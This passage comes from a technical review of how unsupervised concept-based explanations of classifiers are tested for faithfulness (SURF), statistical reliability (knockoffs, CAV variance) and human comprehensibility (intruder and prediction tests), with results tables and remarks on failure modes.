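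Even when the outputs do help, which set of concepts scores better depends on the measure. For the classifier that outputs whether the shapes differ, counting the concepts needed favours $a$ and $c$. Tran and colleagues' total transition effect favours $a$ and $b$, because flipping either one always changes the output, whereas flipping $a$ while $c$ stays the same changes both shapes and leaves the output unchanged. The penalty on large changes also favours $a$ and $b$, because flipping either one changes only one shape.

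The user must decide the rest from prior knowledge. "The shapes differ" is a natural property, so either explanation makes sense here. But if $a$ meant "has a beard" and $b$ meant "is outdoors", few people would accept "exactly one of these is true" as a concept. The user can also label a few images, or provide pairs of images known to differ in a single property. Locatello and colleagues recommend considering such limited supervision.

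To check a small set of binary concepts for this problem, a user can replace a discovered bit with a recoded one, such as $b$ with $c$, then recalculate how many concepts the explanation needs and how much each flip changes the image. If the recoded set does about as well, the user should see both sets.

### Whether the concepts reflect what the classifier computes

A complete set of concepts contains enough information to predict the classifier's output, but a reader may not be able to work out the output from the explanation. Kumar and Ahuja (2025) argue in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* that the usual measures make concept explanations look more faithful than they are.

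Deletion tests, such as the one Bhusal and colleagues used to evaluate FACE, can be unreliable because setting a concept to zero may not remove it entirely, or may disturb other concepts. If the resulting activations are unrealistic, the network's response to them also reveals little about how it treats real images.

The second criticism concerns measures that rebuild the classifier's activations from the concepts. To compute their completeness score, Yeh and colleagues train a neural network to do the rebuilding, a calculation no reader could do in their head. The score also doesn't use the importance values shown to the reader, so those values could be entirely wrong without changing it.

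Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure called SURF, which predicts the score of each class $i$ with a simple sum:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, u_{i,k}$$

Here $u_{i,k}$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the input and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its stated importance for the class. Nothing in the formula needs training. SURF compares these scores with the classifier's real ones across all classes. It then converts both to probabilities and computes

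$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

averaged over inputs. For example, if the classifier gives dog, wolf and fox probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the explanation implies 50%, 40% and 10%, the error is 0.2. The largest possible error is 1.

Faithfulness has no ground truth, so Kumar and Ahuja tested the measures on explanations they could already rank by quality. The perfect explanation used the weights of the classifier's last layer as concepts and importances. They then randomised the importances, and finally the concepts as well. The first three columns show how often the reconstructed output had the same top class as the classifier's output.

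| Explanation | Completeness network | ICE's reconstruction | SURF | SURF's probability error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 9.0% | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| Random importances | 9.0% | 100% | 97.5% | 0.862 |
| Random concepts and importances | 97.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% | 0.883 |

The completeness network did far better with random concepts than with perfect ones. It has about a million trained weights, so its failure on the perfect explanation may be partly a training problem. But its success with random concepts shows how much a trained network can make up for poor concepts. ICE's measure couldn't detect random importances because it doesn't use importances. Agreement on the top class is also a weak test, since in the middle row it stayed at 97.5% while the probabilities were almost entirely wrong. SURF had an advantage because the perfect explanation is the classifier's last layer written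 in exactly the form SURF expects.

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven discovery methods, using five concepts per class and a classifier that distinguishes 101 kinds of object. MCD and HU-MCD represent each concept by several directions in activation space instead of one. CDISCO finds its directions with a standard matrix decomposition.

| Method | Probability error | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
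| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| ConceptSHAP | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

They conclude that none of the methods is faithful. One reason they give is that most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. The concepts for "piano" then do little to explain how the classifier scores a photograph of a crab for "piano", but SURF counts errors on every class. Adding concepts didn't reliably help. For CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE, at least one of the two errors barely improved or got worse.

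A method can score low on SURF and still have found the right concepts. SURF measures whether a reader who adds up the concepts, weighted by importance, would arrive at the classifier's output, which is a reasonable test of an explanation. But CRAFT's importances are shares of the variation in the output and were not intended as weights in a sum, so multiplying by them gives scores on the wrong scale. ConceptSHAP's low score should also be read with caution, because Kumar and Ahuja used a third-party version that they had modified.

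SURF works only at a classifier's last layer, so it needs adapting for most binary concepts. EDUCE's final step is a weighted sum of bits, and one can compare its result directly with a black-box classifier's probabilities. For other sets of concepts, a weighted sum can be the wrong form. In the example with the shapes, $a$ and $b$ completely determine the output, but no weighted sum of them gets more than three of the four pictures right.

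A table would avoid this problem. The on/off model already computes the classifier's average output for each setting of its switches, and with three switches the table would have only eight rows, few enough to read. To test it, one would encode a real image, look up the average output for its code, and compare that with the classifier's output for the original image, using SURF's probability error. As a control, one would shuffle the codes among the images and check that the error rises.

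### Whether the finding would recur

Tran and colleagues compared only the best four of ten runs, so their comparison doesn't show how often a search finds the same concepts. Some concepts may look important only by chance, and statistical methods can limit how many of these are accepted.

Xu, Fukuchi and colleagues (2023), in *Statistically Significant Concept-based Explanation of Image Classifiers via Model Knockoffs*, use one such method. (Three of the four also worked on the on/off model.) It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of irrelevant concepts among those selected:

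1. For each concept, generate a knockoff, a synthetic stand-in, without looking at the classes. The stand-ins have to behave so much like the concepts that swapping any of them with their originals leaves the joint distribution unchanged. For independent bits that are 1 half the time, fresh coin flips are enough. For correlated concepts, the stand-ins must reproduce the correlations.
2. Fit one linear model that predicts the class from the concepts and the stand-ins together, with a penalty that sets many weights to zero.
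3. For each concept $j$, compute $W_j = |b_j| - |\tilde b_j|$, the size of its weight minus the size of its stand-in's weight.
4. Select every concept with $W_j \geq \tau$, where $\tau$ is the smallest positive $t$ that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q .$$

An irrelevant concept is as likely to score below its stand-in as above it. The number of concepts that score at least $t$ below their stand-ins therefore estimates how many of those that score at least $t$ above are irrelevant. Suppose 20 concepts score at least $t$ above and one scores at least $t$ below. The method adds one to the count below, which gives a fraction of $(1 + 1)/20 = 0.1$, so it can select all 20 at a limit of $q = 10\%$.

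Xu and colleagues checked the guarantee by taking concept values from face photographs and inventing class labels that depended on a few known concepts plus noise. With knockoffs, the false discovery rate stayed below the 10% limit. An ordinary regression with the same kind of penalty exceeded that limit in most settings.

The results on a real task were less encouraging at first. Xu and colleagues coloured handwritten digits at random and trained a variational autoencoder on them. Knockoffs selected more than 80% of its latent variables as relevant to the digit, including those for colour and brightness. The method treats a variable as irrelevant only if its true weight is exactly zero, and almost any learned variable is slightly related to the class. Xu and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the weights while training the autoencoder. The method then still selected shape and width,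 but no longer colour or brightness. When they varied each latent variable, the selected ones tended to change a digit classifier's output more often than the others did.

To explain a trained classifier, the method would need the classifier's outputs in place of the true classes, as with HypotheSAEs. The guarantee would still cover only linear relevance. In the shapes example, $a$ and $b$ each have a true weight of zero for predicting whether the shapes differ, so the method would count both as irrelevant.

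The simplest way to generate stand-ins matches only averages and correlations, which is enough for normally distributed values but not for binary concepts. Xu and colleagues train a separate generative model for values that aren't normally distributed.

A small set of concepts is a harder problem, because the numerator in step 4 is at least 1. At a limit of 10%, the method has to select at least ten concepts or none. With only three switches, the fraction is at least $1/3$, so the method selects nothing even if all three score clearly higher than their stand-ins. Knockoffs are therefore better suited to hundreds of candidate statements than to the on/off model, where a user can flip each switch and count the changes in output.

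Random choices within a method can also make its results vary. Kim and colleagues' test for a user-defined concept trains a linear classifier to separate the network's activations for example pictures of the concept from those for random pictures. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary represents the concept. The concept's score for a class is the share of that class's images for which moving the activations slightly in this direction raises the network's output for that class. Different random pictures give different directions, so one run might give a score of 0.7 and the next 0.5, which means no consistent effect.

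Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, derived that, under mild assumptions, the variance of the direction is proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Using ten times as many pictures therefore reduces the variance to a tenth. Experiments on images, text and tables, and on models that combine images and text, closely matched this result.

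In most of the experiments, however, the variance of the scores stopped falling or hardly fell at all as $N$ grew. Wenkmann and Garreau attribute this largely to borderline inputs. For example, suppose a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score for 600 of 1,000 zebra pictures, lowers it for 200, and has almost no effect on the other 200. Tiny errors in the direction determine whether those 200 count as raised or lowered. If they all count the same way, the score is either 0.6 or 0.8, no matter how precise the direction becomes.

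Averaging the scores of $s$ separate runs divides the variance by $s$. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend spreading a fixed number of random pictures over several runs for a stable score, and using them all in one run for a stable direction. They study only the choice of random pictures. Earlier research they summarise found that the direction also depends on the layer, the set of example pictures, and where in the picture the concept appears.

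These results are for user-defined concepts. Unsupervised discovery also has to find the concepts, so its results will probably vary more. The problem with borderline inputs applies to any binary concept made by thresholding a continuous score. If many inputs score near the threshold, their bits can change from run to run even though the concept hardly changes.

The most direct test for binary concepts is to repeat the whole search with new random starts and resampled data, then compare the bits that different runs assign to the same inputs. The comparison has to correct for chance agreement, because two statistically independent concepts that each apply to 5% of inputs agree on $0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 90.5\%$ of them, mostly where both are absent. Mutual information is zero for independent concepts, and it is as high for a concept and its opposite as for two identical concepts, so it still shows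 a match when one run finds the opposite of another run's concept.

### Whether people recognise and use the concepts

An intruder test measures whether people can recognise a concept. Participants see several examples of the concept and one example that doesn't belong, and try to pick out the one that doesn't. LCBM's user study included such questions. A prediction test measures whether people learn anything about the model from an explanation. Participants see the explanation and are asked what the model's output was.

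Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Comprehensibility of Text Explanations via Unsupervised Concept Discovery*, used both tests to evaluate ECO-Concept, a text classifier with a concept layer. Its training uses a language model as a substitute for a human reader:

1. The model learns 20 concepts, which compete for each word of a text. A concept's value is the total attention it gives to all the words, and the classifier predicts the class from a weighted sum of these values. Additional loss terms encourage each concept to respond to similar content in different texts, and different concepts to respond to different content.
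2. GPT-4o reads the ten texts that most activate a concept, with the attention values marked, and either summarises the concept in at most ten words or reports that it finds no connection.
3. GPT-4o-mini receives only the summary and marks the matching words in 100 other texts.
4. Further training reduces the difference between these marks and the model's own attention, with more weight on important concepts. If GPT-4o found no connection, training pushes the concept's attention towards zero.

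The last three steps repeat until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds. The finished model was about as accurate as an unrestricted network on all seven datasets. In the intruder test, participants looked for the odd one out among four texts, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Sun and colleagues compared ECO-Concept with ConceptSHAP, Cockatiel and ProtoTEx. Cockatiel factorises activations much as CRAFT does, and ProtoTEx compares texts with learned prototypes.

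| Method | Restaurants | Beer | Hotels | Films | News | Tweets | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTEx | 50% | 50% | 48% | 68% | 75% | 73% | 35% |
| ConceptSHAP | 55% | 48% | 48% | 63% | 68% | 85% | 43% |
| Cockatiel | 67% | 63% | 67% | 83% | 77% | 85% | 68% |
| ECO-Concept | 77% | 75% | 77% | 90% | 90% | 87% | 70% |

ECO-Concept is ahead on every dataset, but it leads Cockatiel by only one answer on tweets and on citations. Each percentage comes from about 60 answers, three for each of 20 concepts.

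In the prediction test, 24 participants first classified beer reviews and news items themselves, then predicted the model's output while viewing an explanation.

| Explanation | Beer | News |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 71% |
| ConceptSHAP | 83% | 78% |
| ProtoTEx | 95% | 78% |
| Cockatiel | 97% | 83% |
| ECO-Concept | 98% | 87% |

Explanations clearly helped, though the differences between the best methods are again only one or two answers. Part of the improvement may come from seeing the same texts a second time. A larger concern is that participants could predict the output without understanding the concepts, because the explanations showed how much each concept contributed to each class and participants could see which class had the larger contributions. On beer reviews, they were also slightly less confident with ECO-Concept's explanations than without any (4.45 compared with 4.52).

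Using a language model to judge readability has a drawback if the aim is to explain an existing classifier. Step 4 suppresses concepts that GPT-4o can't describe, and these could include an unfamiliar shortcut that the classifier relies on. ECO-Concept's explanation stays accurate because this step changes the model being explained, but in a surrogate for an existing classifier, the same step could hide the shortcut.

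Intruder tests work for binary concepts with one change. The examples should be a random sample of the inputs marked "has", rather than the inputs that activate the concept most strongly, and the intruder should be a random input marked "lacks". ECO-Concept's values would first need a cut-off to make them binary. They also grow with the length of the text, since a phrase that occurs twice counts twice.

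The prediction test works unchanged for has-or-lacks explanations, and it can be made stricter than the version above. Participants could see which concepts are present but not their contributions, or they could predict what the classifier would output for a changed input. For example, someone who has read why the classifier labeled a letter an E should be able to predict its output if the middle stroke were missing.

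### Failures that all four tests can miss

A concept can pass every test and still reveal a bad classifier. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* describes a model for dashboard-camera images whose concepts mostly captured the background and ignored red lights. Such a concept might be easy to recognise, recur in every run and predict the output well. The explanation would then be accurate, but someone who knows about driving would have to identify the fault in the classifier.

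The survey also reports that unsupervised models often assign completely different concepts to inputs of the same class, and that the problem is worse when the same task involves a different kind of image. With binary concepts, a user can check for this by comparing how often each concept is present in each class between the original collection and a second one. Repeating the search on one collection wouldn't reveal the problem.

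An attacker could also make a small change to an input that adds or removes a concept while the predicted class stays the same. The survey describes such attacks on models with labelled concepts, but nothing suggests that models with unlabelled concepts are safer. Sun and colleagues tested a milder version by replacing 5% of the words in a text with synonyms or misspellings. The order of ECO-Concept's three most important concepts stayed much the same, with a rank correlation between 0.90 and 0.95, where 1 means an identical order. However, their changes were random, while an attacker would choose the most damaging ones.

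Finally, some models with labelled concepts still mark a concept as present when the part of the image that shows it is covered. This is simple to test for binary concepts that occupy a definite place in the image. If the bit for "beak" stays on when the beak is covered, the model is inferring the beak from the rest of the bird, so "it has a beak" doesn't describe what the model detected.
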